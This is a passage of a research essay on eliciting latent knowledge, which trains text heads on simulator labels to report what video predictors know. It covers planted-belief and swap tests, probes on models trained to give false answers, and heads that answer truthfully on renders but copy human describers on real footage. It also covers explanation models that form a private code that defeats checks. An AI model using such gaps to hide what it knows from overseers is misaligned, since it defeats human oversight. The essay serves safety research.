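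The planted-belief test would need a slight change for a video predictor. The experimenter would train the head, freeze it, and then retrain the predictor on altered footage in which, for example, blue balls pass through a particular wall. The experimenter would then check that the predictor forecasts this and that the head still answers ordinary questions correctly. The second check is needed because retraining can change how the predictor stores everything else. Finally, the head would answer questions about a blue ball in the original simulator, where walls are solid. A direct translator would wrongly put the ball on the far side of the wall, while a self-reasoning head would expect it to bounce.

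The translator therefore loses accuracy in this test, so accuracy alone can't identify it. True-state labels complicate the result because they reward a head for correcting the predictor's habitual errors, and a head that had learned some corrections might repeat the new mistake only part of the time. Beliefs planted by narrow training may also be unusually easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that the tools that failed on ordinary behavior had helped in earlier tests with planted behavior.

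### Swapping and editing the state

Swapping activations is the easiest test, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses it to check that a readout responds to the activation it receives. Suppose the question is about a scene with a green ball, but the state comes from a scene with a red one. If the head outputs "red", the answer came from the state rather than from general knowledge or the question-only shortcuts that templates can create. However, a self-reasoning head that reconstructs the scene from the state would also output "red".

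A partial swap is more informative. DreamerV3's latent states, for example, come in sequence, so an experimenter could keep the states for the observed steps and replace the imagined ones with states from a different plan. A direct translator would then describe the outcome of the substituted plan, while a head that extrapolates from the last observed state would still describe the original outcome.

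Direct edits target a single fact. Kneifl and colleagues' work on rolling balls shows half of this test, since shifting a video generator's internal activity along the "rolling right" direction made some balls change course. The other half would be to check whether the same shift changes a text head's answer about which way the ball will roll. If only the forecast changes, the head isn't relying on the feature that drives it, whereas a change in only the head's answer means the head is reading something the predictor doesn't use.

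Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to the layer 12 activations of a language model, Qwen3-8B, and checked whether the head's description mentioned the concept. The head was trained on layer 24, but it reported the added concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that read 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the edits. A failed edit test may therefore mean only that the head reads the wrong layer.

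They also trained the head for accuracy in a short final phase, in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The descriptions became more accurate, but the head became less sensitive to the edits. The judge checked claims against the text, so the head would have lost reward for reporting an added concept, which wasn't in the text. True-state labels can penalize a text head in the same way.

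Checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it doesn't establish that the description is true. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this check compares vectors, not claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which one head began its training with implausible claims. After training, its descriptions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal head, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how the model that writes the description and the model that rebuilds the activation can develop a private code, in which false statements still carry the information needed to rebuild the activation.

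### Linear probes on models that give false answers

Earlier work with simpler readouts gave more encouraging results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, a model answering for Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

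Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes never saw a false answer in training. They could have learned to find either the truth or whatever the model was about to output, since the two were the same for Alice. The researchers measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

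(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's false answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on Alice's correct ones, 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, or an AUROC of a little under 0.8. The figure was 89% when training covered all difficulty levels and differed from the test only in the change from Alice to Bob.

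Bob's addition rule requires the model to compute the true sum, so it is unsurprising that probes can still read it. But in another task, Bob's answers depended only on whether a sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never", and the probes still recovered 86% of the gap. On a set of science questions, they recovered only 40%. Probes worked better on middle layers than on late ones, where information about the model's upcoming output may be mixed in.

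Later tests have been less favorable. When Jayabahu fitted probes only to trials with an ally, the same ambiguity arose, and some of the probes ranked the answers for rivals almost perfectly backwards. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods, including probes trained only on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy in judging solutions to math problems when the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Changes of punctuation or tense made much less difference. On political statements, nearly all the methods were better at tracking which side a statement favored than whether it was true.

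The easy-question probe did better at detecting malicious computer commands, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion version. No method was reliable on all the challenges. A text head trained on simple scenes could likewise learn to report something more prominent than the truth, such as how ordinary the video looks. A simulator lets the trainer guard against this by making ordinary-looking videos for each answer, at least for features the trainer has thought of.

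### A robot whose instructions change meaning

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether the knowledge a probe finds is in the model or in the probe. The probe's labels came from a simulator. In Karel, a teaching language, short programs move a robot around a grid with instructions such as `move` and `turnLeft`. Jin and Rinard trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Five pairs of starting and final grids preceded each program, but the text never showed the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

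As the model wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard ran the program so far and recorded the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained probes to recover these facts from the model's internal state. A probe could have succeeded because the model tracked the robot, or because the state held only the instructions and the probe had learned to work out the robot's movements from them.

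To separate these explanations, the researchers changed what the instructions mean, which MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* likens to a "Bizarro World". One variant swapped left and right, and the other gave every instruction a different meaning, so that `move`, for example, turned the robot left. They kept the programs and the model's internal states, ran the programs again under the new meanings, and trained new probes on the resulting positions. A probe that works from a list of instructions should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones, but the task is harder if the state already contains the robot's original position.

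| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small neural network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Small neural network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on the three facts into one percentage. All the probes were less accurate under the changed meanings, so the original meanings were easier to decode from the model's state. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model had learned something about what the instructions do, and that the control makes it safer to use more powerful probes.

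However, the largest probe had the smallest margin in both variants. With all the meanings changed, it lost 6.2 points, compared with 10.1 for the linear probe and 12.4 for the smaller network. A language model with billions of parameters might learn either set of meanings about equally well, so the scores would no longer distinguish the explanations. An experimenter could instead compare how many labelled examples the head needs to learn each set. Rinard also told MIT News that the experiments weren't designed to show whether the model uses its representation of the robot to solve the task.

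### How these results fit together

The studies differ in how much the reader can compute or recall on its own. A linear probe can't add the numbers in a sum to check the stated total, or recall which board games are popular in a country. When Mallen and colleagues' probes judge a hard sum correctly, the language model must have done most of the computation. A text head that is itself a language model can recover the numbers and then add them, and it can guess a stranger's favorite food from a name.

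They also differ in where the knowledge is held. The currency questions needed only the input text and common knowledge, which the baseline also had. Mallen and colleagues asked about conclusions that the target had to reach from the prompt, and the activations still held these conclusions when the output was false. The made-up biographies were in the target's weights, but a prompt that gave only a name may not have brought them into its activations. A head could therefore tie with a text-only baseline on currencies and fail on biographies, even though a linear probe can read the truth from a model giving false answers.

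For a video predictor, the nearest match to Mallen and colleagues' case is a fact the predictor must infer to make its forecast, such as the strength of gravity. Kneifl and colleagues' probes could read this from video generators. But we can't tell from the language-model results whether a large text head would use the value the predictor has inferred or make its own estimate from the ball's path, which the predictor's state also contains.

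Unlike most of the heads above, a text head for video also can't be a copy of the model it reads. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to predict how edits to Qwen3-8B's activations would change its output, and Qwen3-8B itself did best. In the PersonaQA study, a Ministral head trained on Llama 3's activations got none of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for a Llama head. But when Zhao and colleagues put a trained adapter between the models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered about as much from Llama's activations as Llama did, with overall scores of 0.62 and 0.61. The failure therefore seems to depend on how the two models are connected. However, both are language models that learned from similar text, and a video predictor may organize its state quite differently.

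### Leaving a law out of the questions

People want a direct translator because it might answer questions that the labels don't cover. The held-back law tests whether it can, and an experimenter could run this test with two simulated worlds that differ in one respect. Both contain balls, walls and striped floor tiles, but striped tiles stop a ball dead in world A and have no effect in world B. The experimenter trains a separate predictor on unlabelled footage from each world, and the two predictors learn different laws.

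Each predictor then gets its own text head. The two heads train on the same clips, questions and true-state labels, and every clip ends before any ball touches a tile. The questions include whether a ball will reach the wall, but only when no tile is in its path. When a tile is in the way, the questions are about other things, such as the ball's color.

The question generator has to leave out all questions about where a ball ends up if a tile lies in its path, even those with the same answer in both worlds. A slow ball heading for a tile fails to reach the wall in either world, while a fast one gets different answers. If the generator kept the questions whose answers match, the only remaining examples with a tile in the path would have the answer "no". The head could then learn from the labels that tiles go with "no", which would reveal the law.

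In the test, both heads see clips of fast balls heading for tiles and are asked whether the ball will reach the wall. The right answer is "no" in world A and "yes" in world B. A self-reasoning head would probably answer "yes" in both, because fast balls reached the wall in its training examples. Whatever it answers, its accuracy over the two worlds should be about 50%, even with general knowledge, because the clips and training labels are the same in both. If the answers differ systematically between the worlds over repeated training runs, the difference must come from the predictors.

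To interpret the score, the experimenter also needs a reference head, trained on the same states with the tile questions included. If a is the test accuracy of the original heads and c that of the reference heads, the share of the available improvement that the original heads achieve is

(a − 0.5) / (c − 0.5).

For example, an accuracy of 80% and a reference of 95% give 0.30 / 0.45, or about two thirds. If the reference heads also score near 50%, either the predictors haven't learned the law or they store it in a form that these heads can't read. In either case, we can't use the test to judge the original heads.

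A low score with a good reference still has two explanations: the head may work out the answers itself, or it may translate only the features that its training questions required. Suppose the predictor represents a ball stopped by a tile differently from a ball that slows down by itself. A head that had learned to read only the second representation would miss the tile's effect. The head could also learn to disregard the law, because every predictor state from world A comes from a model that has learned it, and Bersia and Gaintseva's heads show that training can teach a head to disregard something that is always present. Repeating the experiment with several laws would help, especially if some resemble the events in the training questions and others don't.

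The experiment needs two predictors, which is practical with a small world model such as DreamerV3. For a model the size of V-JEPA 2, the experimenter could take two copies of one trained predictor and continue training each on footage from a different world. That would take less compute but bring back the concern that knowledge from narrow training is unusually easy to read. Mixing the new footage with a large amount of ordinary video should reduce this problem. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues similarly chose secret-keeping models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation.

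## From rendered scenes to real footage and free questions

The tests described so far take place mostly inside simulators or language models, but people want answers about real places. There are three gaps between the simulator a head is trained on and real use. The appearance gap is the difference between rendered and filmed pictures. A simulated vault has no dust, glare or motion blur unless someone programs them. The content gap covers objects, events and base rates that the simulator lacks or gets wrong, such as a method of theft the simulator's author never thought of. The language gap is the difference between the generator's templates and the questions people ask. A template might be "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", while a guard might ask "Does anything in there look off?"

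A score on real footage usually mixes all three. Two early tests built on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, each isolate one.

### New color combinations and people's questions

CLEVR's companion dataset CoGenT changes only the content of the scenes and keeps the same renderer and question templates. In the training scenes, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test scenes, cubes and cylinders exchange colors. Spheres can be any of the eight colors in both sets. One early model named the colors of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in familiar combinations and 51% in new ones.

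Better models had the same problem. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) describes a model that turns each question into a program and runs it with small neural networks. Its overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. According to the paper, a model that never sees a red cube has no incentive to learn that "red" is a color and not a shape. *MDETR* (2021) presents a transformer that also learns to locate the objects mentioned in a question. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 76.7% overall, and from 99.98% to 34.68% on questions about an object's shape. A model that recognized every sphere but mistook every cube for a cylinder and every cylinder for a cube would score about a third, so this model had probably learned to infer shape from color.

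Every training label in CoGenT was correct, but correct labels can't teach a model to distinguish two properties that always occur together, as in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. If every simulated theft happened at night, a text head might learn to report a theft whenever the vault was dark.

After extra training on 30,000 questions about 3,000 images with the new combinations, the program-based model's accuracy on those combinations rose to 92.7%, but its accuracy on the original ones dropped from 96.6% to 76.1%. The researchers expected that training on both sets together would reduce this loss.

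CLEVR-Humans uses CLEVR's images with new questions. Crowd workers saw the images and wrote questions they thought a smart robot would find hard. The answers had to come from CLEVR's list of answers.

| Model | CLEVR's own questions | People's questions | People's questions, after training on such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-based model, *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
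| Transformer, *MDETR* | 99.7 | 59.9 | 81.7 |

Unfamiliar words explain part of the drop, and a modern language model would know most of them. Other causes would remain, because people use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's definitions and ask questions that CLEVR's functions can't express, such as "What color is the object with a unique shape?"

Three workers answered each of these questions, and the researchers discarded a question if most of the workers got it wrong. This removes bad questions when the scene shows simple objects in plain view, but in a vault with a convincing fake diamond, it would remove exactly the questions whose true answers differ from what viewers believe. Training on people's questions can also pass on their habits. *FiLM* (2017) reports that its model picked up the human preference for identifying objects by shape.

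A trainer could keep people's questions but replace their answers with ones a program computes from the simulator's record. This would also correct people's ordinary mistakes. People got 92.6% of a sample of CLEVR's own questions right, while the strongest version of the program-based model got 96.9%. Questions that no program can express would still have no label.

### From simulated rooms to real walkthroughs

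SIMS-V, the collection of simulated rooms described earlier, mostly avoids the language gap because Brown and colleagues gave its questions the same format as VSI-Bench, a test on videos of real rooms. The simulated videos follow an agent as it moves through furnished houses of three to eight rooms and turns a full circle in each room. The researchers trained two vision-language models on 25,000 questions of three types: the distance between two objects, the direction of an object from a given viewpoint, and the order in which objects appear. They compared each model's scores before and after this training.

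| Test on real images or video | LLaVA-Video-7B, before and after | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, overall | 36.0 → 44.4 | 35.0 → 40.4 |
| Order of appearance (trained) | 31.9 → 58.3 | 27.8 → 48.9 |
| Distance in meters (trained) | 15.2 → 35.2 | 14.8 → 31.2 |
| Room size (not trained) | 24.1 → 38.1 | 23.1 → 29.1 |
| Object size (not trained) | 46.9 → 41.2 | 47.6 → 44.9 |
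| Counting (not trained) | 49.7 → 46.5 | 53.2 → 51.0 |
| OpenEQA, questions for robots and other agents | 34.6 → 43.2 | 42.1 → 42.2 |
| VideoMME, general video questions | 63.3 → 63.1 | 58.3 → 59.0 |

Two of the trained skills carried over strongly to real rooms in both models, despite the difference in appearance. Direction improved less, by 4.9 and 6.7 points. LLaVA-Video reached 42.5 overall after only 5,000 training examples. Training on a mixture of question types that mirrored the whole benchmark produced worse results than training on the three types alone.

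Transfer beyond VSI-Bench is less certain. On OpenEQA, one model gained 8.6 points and the other 0.1, although both use the same image encoder and language model.

Counting shows the effect of the content gap. In a separate experiment, training on 5,000 simulated counting questions lowered the open-ended counting score by 22.4 points. Brown and colleagues suggest that the simulated questions involve a greater variety of objects than the real ones. Base rates may also matter. On VSI-Bench, always answering counting questions with "2", the most common answer, scores 62.1, more than either model scored before or after training. A model that learned the simulator's typical counts would lose some of the benefit of guessing "2", even if it counted just as well.

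### Robots and agents trained in simulators

Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, used computed answers to help a robot act. They trained a robot controller entirely in simulated kitchens, on data that included about a million question–answer pairs. A program wrote these pairs from the simulator's record, using nine templates. The questions included how far a mug is from the robot's base, whether a gripper is closed and what the robot should do next.

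To measure the benefit of the questions, Baik and Lee trained another controller without them and tested both on five tasks in a physical mock kitchen, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, with 20 attempts at each task. The controller trained with questions completed 54.4% of the steps on average, compared with 42.2% for the one trained without them. Judging by the variation between attempts, this difference is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the questions, the robot often failed because it grasped objects imprecisely.

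The researchers tested the model on 1,369 new question–answer pairs. The median error in an object's position was 6 cm, and the model named the current step correctly 69% of the time. All of the pairs were simulated, so these results don't show whether correct answers carry over to real kitchens. The last stage of training also no longer included questions.

The study did compare Baik and Lee's controller with one that learned from people, but those people supplied movements rather than answers. Operators guided a robot through each task 200 times in the mock kitchen. The controller trained on their demonstrations did better than Baik and Lee's in that kitchen, at 67.8%, but scored only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. Baik and Lee's averaged 57% in the pantry and 58.5% in the home.

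*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (Bredis, Dereka and colleagues, 2025) describes VL-DAC, a method that trains a vision-language model by reinforcement learning, without written answers. The model writes commands such as "turn left", the simulator carries them out, and the model receives a reward for reaching the goal. The environments are deliberately simple, including plain 3D rooms, household tasks and an online shop. A run of 50,000 steps with Qwen2-VL-7B took 20 hours on one processor.

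Training on household tasks raised the average score on BALROG, a set of video games, from 3.94% to 6.02%, a relative gain of about 50%. Both scores are low, though, and the games aren't real footage. On real video, the gains were small. The route-planning score in VSI-Bench rose from 30.93 to 32.47 in a single training run. The score for judging directions fell slightly after the household tasks, from 32.01 to 31.61, and rose to 33.05 after training in a single plain room. Scores on general image and video tests hardly changed.

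VL-DAC's rewards depend on what happened in the simulator, so a viewer's mistake can't affect them. However, VL-DAC rewards actions, not statements, so a model could describe the room wrongly and still be rewarded for reaching the door.

None of these three studies compared computed answers with answers that people wrote for the same scenes. The comparison would be fairly simple for SIMS-V. People could watch the videos and answer 25,000 of its questions, and the researchers could train a second copy of the model on those answers. Testing both models on questions about real rooms, with measured answers, would then show how much the source of the labels matters.

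### What better scores on real video leave open

A higher score on real video shows that a skill carried over, but not that a text head reads a predictor. The systems in these studies join language models to image encoders and have no separate predictor.

Attaching the same heads to a predictor would not show whether a head is a direct translator or does its own reasoning, because most of the benchmark questions can be answered from the footage. Brown and colleagues deliberately exclude questions about barely visible objects. A head that does its own reasoning could therefore improve as much as a direct translator.

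A more useful test would need real scenes that mislead viewers but have known answers. Researchers could film a closed box while an assistant swaps its contents through a hidden flap. The predictor would need some evidence of the swap, perhaps from a sensor reading that people don't know how to interpret. A few hundred clips might be enough, and they should include tricks that the simulator never contained.

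The appearance gap is also unusual for a predictor such as V-JEPA 2, because the predictor learned from real video while the head's labels describe renders. If the predictor represents an object's position the same way in both, a head trained on renders may work on real video with little adjustment. An experimenter can check this by fitting a probe to rendered clips and testing it on real clips with measured positions. Assuming that the head will transfer would be risky, since even a change of background color noticeably increased errors in Berg and colleagues' Semantic World Models.

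### Translating renders and imitating describers

Trainers may want to include real footage in the head's training, and the easiest labels to get are captions that people have already written. Training on those captions creates a risk that the head will learn to translate the predictor's state when the video looks rendered, but imitate human descriptions when it looks real.

The earlier vault example shows why training would favor this. Suppose half the training scenes are renders labeled with the true state and half are real videos labeled by human describers. Swaps occur in 10% of each half, and the predictor's signal is equally reliable in both. Every video looks normal, so the describers always answer "present". The table gives each head's average loss in nats.

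| Head | Renders, true-state labels | Real video, human labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates in both cases | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Best head that can't distinguish renders from real video | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Translates renders, imitates describers on real video | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The head that changes its behavior has the lowest loss. It would pass every test on rendered swaps but answer "present" if a thief swapped the real diamond.

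Its advantage over the best head that can't distinguish the two kinds of video is

I(A; D | S),

where A is the answer in the training data, D is the kind of video and S is the predictor's signal. This conditional mutual information is zero only if the answers depend on the signal in the same way in both kinds of video. Here it is about 0.05 nats.

Robots trained on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations show similar behavior. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) studied controllers that push an object across a table. A probe on the controller's final layer classified the input as simulated or real with 74% to 93% accuracy, so this information was still present just before the controller output an action.

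A further experiment used two simulators, with one standing in for the real world. Making them look identical improved the controller's success when their physics matched but reduced it when their physics differed. When the physics differed, adding an explicit marker for each simulator restored the controller's success. So the difference in appearance was useful when the two simulators required different actions. For a text head, conflicting labels would correspond to conflicting physics.

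Forcing the head to ignore the difference would not solve this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined controllers that represent simulated and real observations identically even though the correct actions differ. In a small controlled example, the controller's outputs scattered between the two sets of actions. Similarly, in the vault, a head that can't distinguish the two kinds of video does best by giving a swap a probability of 42% when the signal is active, halfway between the translator's 83% and the describers' zero.

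Neither robotics paper trained a text head, so this remains an analogy. An experimenter could test it by using an image generator to make a rendered video of a swap look filmed, then asking the same question about both versions. If the answer changed from "absent" to "present", a probe could check whether the predictor's signal had survived the conversion. If it had, the text head would be at fault.

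The danger can arise even if the trainer adds no captions, because vision-language models have usually learned from human descriptions of photographs before anyone attaches them to a predictor. Training on renders may then teach such a model to translate renders, but it may still describe real footage the way it learned to from those human descriptions.

### Remedies and their costs

Varied rendering, also called domain randomization, is the easiest way to reduce the appearance gap. Baik and Lee varied the camera position, the colors of objects and the brightness of the light, and used 33 wall materials and 18 floor materials. The aim is for a real kitchen to look like another variation of the simulated ones. The program can recompute every label automatically, so it mainly takes computing time. It's hard to say which changes are worth making, because Baik and Lee did not test them separately.

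Varied rendering also does little to make up for missing content. In the table-pushing experiments, performance was least sensitive to a shift in average color and much more sensitive to errors in physics or in the task. Removing the last mismatch in physics improved the controller by 15.5%. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* therefore recommends matching the physics as closely as possible without insisting on perfect rendering. That advice probably applies more to questions about contacts and collisions than to questions about where furniture is.

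Varied rendering also leaves the conflict between true-state labels and human captions in place, but measuring real scenes removes it. Depth cameras, motion-capture markers or 3D scans can record where things are, and the same question generator can then write the answers. Training on these labels does not reward a head for imitating viewers of real footage.

Such data seem valuable. *Cambrian-S* (2025) compared sources of training data for spatial questions and found that annotated real videos helped most, followed by simulated data, then automatically annotated images. The ranking partly reflects the advantage of video over still images, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. In the experiments with two simulators, doubling the data from the one that stood in for the real world reduced the error in the controller's actions by about a third, while doubling the data from the other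 reduced it by about 18%.

But measuring real scenes is slow, because someone has to install and calibrate the equipment, name the objects and check the results. Mistakes still get through, as in VSI-Bench's stored answers. Models can also learn the conventions of one set of annotators. *Cambrian-P* (2026) added training on the camera's position and orientation, which raised the average score from 50.1 to 52.0 on ReVSI, a re-annotated version of VSI-Bench. The gain on the original benchmark was larger, which the paper suggests is partly because the model's training data resemble VSI-Bench's labels.

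The equipment must also measure the right fact. A depth camera can't distinguish a diamond from a replica of the same shape. To tell them apart, someone would have to tag the original stone or keep a record while staging the swap.

Keeping human captions of real footage out of the head's training removes the reward for imitating describers, but it also removes a large source of varied language. The CLEVR-Humans results show how badly a model can do when it is trained only on templated questions. Training on simulated questions alone can also make a model lose other skills. Brown and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the performance drops they saw, and propose mixing in general instruction data. If that mixture included human descriptions of real videos, a text head would again be rewarded for imitating describers.

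A trainer could mix in text without pictures, which would preserve the head's vocabulary without teaching it to describe real footage as a viewer would. Starting from a language model that has never learned from captioned images would also be safer, although the trainer would lose the benefit of training on those images.

If the trainer can't do without captions, another option is to state in each question whether the answer should be a viewer's or the one in the record. This repeats the problem in CoGenT if "viewer" always goes with real video and "record" always goes with renders, because the head can then ignore the wording and respond to the video's appearance. People could describe some of the renders to provide "viewer" answers for them, but the trainer would also need real videos with "record" answers. That means measuring some real scenes, though perhaps not many, since the program-based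 CLEVR model learned its new combinations of color and shape from about 1,000 images.

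## Where no true-state label can be written

Measuring real scenes and varying simulated ones both assume that someone can write down the correct answer. This assumption can fail in four ways.

| What is missing | Example in the vault | What a simulator can supply |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that connects the record to a word | Did anyone tamper with the camera? | every movement and command, but no entry for "tampered with" |
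| Computing power | A burst of memory accesses corrupts the camera's software | a rough shortcut in place of the full physics |
| Scientific knowledge | An attack exploits a property of transistors that nobody has discovered | nothing, because no variable or rule covers it |
| Shared variables | The predictor forecasts a fire using quantities that have no name | temperatures and positions, which may not match those quantities |

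### Words without a rule

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the rule is easy to write. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to three fixed rules. The people in the example see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that always has five cells and moves diagonally. A question generator with access to every cell could find that object by searching for its exact pattern.

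"Harmed" has no such pattern. A rule that counts a guard as harmed when a blow exceeds a certain force would miss a guard whom a thief drugs, locks in or cheats. Such a rule would resemble FlowBench's maximum gap for "touching". A longer list of harms would still miss others. "Tampered with" also depends on purpose and permission. A technician installing an approved update and a thief installing a malicious one may press the same keys.

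People could judge such questions after inspecting the simulator's record instead of the video. A fake diamond wouldn't fool them, because the record shows that it is fake. They would still disagree about what counts as harm, and they could overlook an important entry among thousands. Even so, a head trained to imitate these judges would be much more useful than one trained to imitate people who saw only the video.

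### What the authors could not specify

A simulator can hold an answer that no viewer could work out. Suppose the program generates a random message, encrypts it and shows only the scrambled text on a screen in the vault. Nobody watching could recover the message in a reasonable time, but the question generator can read it from the record. The simulator's author didn't choose the message, but the generator can look it up only because the author wrote the encryption routine and the variable that stores the message.

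Sometimes a simulator's designers know the rules but lack the computing power to run them. Repeatedly accessing one location in a memory chip can corrupt nearby locations, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a possible first step in an attack on the camera. An eight-gigabyte chip stores more than 60 billion bits, so simulating the charge behind each one in every training scene would be impractical. The designers would write a shortcut instead, for example that the camera freezes after a million accesses. The label "the camera is showing old footage" is then correct for the simulated scene. But if a real chip fails after half a million accesses, some commands that are harmless in the simulator would disable a real camera.

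Nobody can write even a shortcut for an attack that relies on undiscovered physics, but the simulator still assigns a label. If the attack's commands happen to occur in a simulated scene, they do nothing, the diamond stays where it is, and the label is "present". That label is correct for the simulated scene. But a predictor trained on real footage may have inferred that these commands corrupt the camera, and the label would train the head to disregard that inference. Such scenes should be rare, because random commands would seldom form an attack, but nobody would know which ones to remove.

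### Simulators that learn from video

A learned simulator is a network trained on recorded footage to generate video in response to actions. Nobody writes its physics, so it might reproduce effects that nobody understands. However, its internal state is a long list of unnamed numbers, with no entry where a question generator could look up the diamond, so it supplies no true-state labels.

Finding the diamond in the learned simulator's numbers is the same problem as finding it in the predictor's. The Alignment Research Center raised this objection in 2022 while reviewing proposals to train heads in simulation. It thought a wide range of realistic simulations would be prohibitively difficult to write by hand, and it expected learned simulations to raise the same question about what they represent.

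Probes don't solve this, because they need labels too. Kneifl and colleagues took their labels from a hand-written physics engine. A probe trained on such labels can label generated video, but only for quantities the hand-written simulator already records. People or a vision-language model could label the generated frames, but a convincing fake would still deceive them. A learned program that changes only the appearance of a rendered scene is safer, because the simulator's record remains valid as long as the program doesn't alter what happens in the scene.

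### Expanding what people understand

If the authors' knowledge limits the labels, one response is to expand that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues turned to this idea in their 2021 report after concluding that labels from a human operator weren't enough. AI assistants, assumed for the sake of argument to be honest, would help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and understand the results. People would then use what they had learned to operate the vault and write the answers. A simulator's author could use the same help, adding a new variable or rule after each discovery. Once someone had found the transistor effect, for example, the question generator could label scenes involving it.

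They object that science and gradient descent may need different amounts of compute to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent keeps any change that improves a network's predictions, while science looks for changes that people can understand. The report gives the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version might take much less compute than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more compute than training the predictor itself, because developers would otherwise be tempted to do without it. With so little extra compute, people might never catch up with what the predictor has learned.

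The argument shows that such a gap is possible, but not how large it would be. A simulator's author also needs to understand only the parts of what the predictor has learned that could change the answers to the questions people ask.

Christiano and colleagues next consider using gradient descent to search for the understanding directly. This proposal, called imitative generalization, searches for changes to a person's model of the world that would let people predict the data as well as possible. Ideally, people would gain an accurate account of transistors and keep their concept of a diamond. But the best model for prediction may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, or it may keep the old names with different meanings. People could then use it to forecast the video but not to answer questions about anything else. This problem is an ontology mismatch, in which the objects and variables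 in one description of the world don't correspond to those in another.

A thought experiment in the report shows why a complete record doesn't remove the mismatch. Aliens who are simulating our universe give us their code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that renders the simulation as video. We now have all the underlying rules, which might have taken us tens of thousands of years to discover, and we can watch ourselves walking around and talking.

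A question generator for this simulator would have the full privileged state, complete physics and all the computing power it needed. It still couldn't label "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" until someone had worked out which patterns in the aliens' variables are diamonds. Christiano and colleagues think people might manage this in a few years, and that the correct mapping might seem obvious once found. This didn't satisfy them, because they couldn't describe how people would recognize the correct mapping in general. A rule that detects whatever makes people believe there is a diamond would also pass every check on scenes that people judge correctly.

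Ordinary simulators avoid this problem because programmers name an object, such as the diamond, when they create it, and then write rules for how it moves. The mapping from the record to the word is therefore correct by construction, at least for concrete objects, but it doesn't show how the predictor represents the same object.

### Predictors with other variables

Even a simple predictor can use variables that people wouldn't choose. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, presented a method that estimates from video how many numbers describe a physical system's state and proposes what those numbers might be, without prior knowledge of physics. A swinging pendulum needs two. A physicist would choose its angle and speed, but any two numbers that determine the angle and speed would do. According to *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics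 from Videos* (2024), the variables learned without extra constraints were highly disorganized in all four systems it studied, including a single pendulum. Constraints that favored smoothness made them more coherent.

A text head could learn to convert a predictor's unfamiliar variables for a pendulum into its angle, because a simulator can supply the angle as a label. Fire, which Chen and colleagues also filmed, may be harder, because people have few words for the quantities that determine how a flame flickers, and a simulator's grid of temperatures may not contain them in a simple form. The generator can't label a variable that exists only in the predictor, because it can label only the variables in its own record.

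Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits well had learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, using forces computed from the simulation as labels. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

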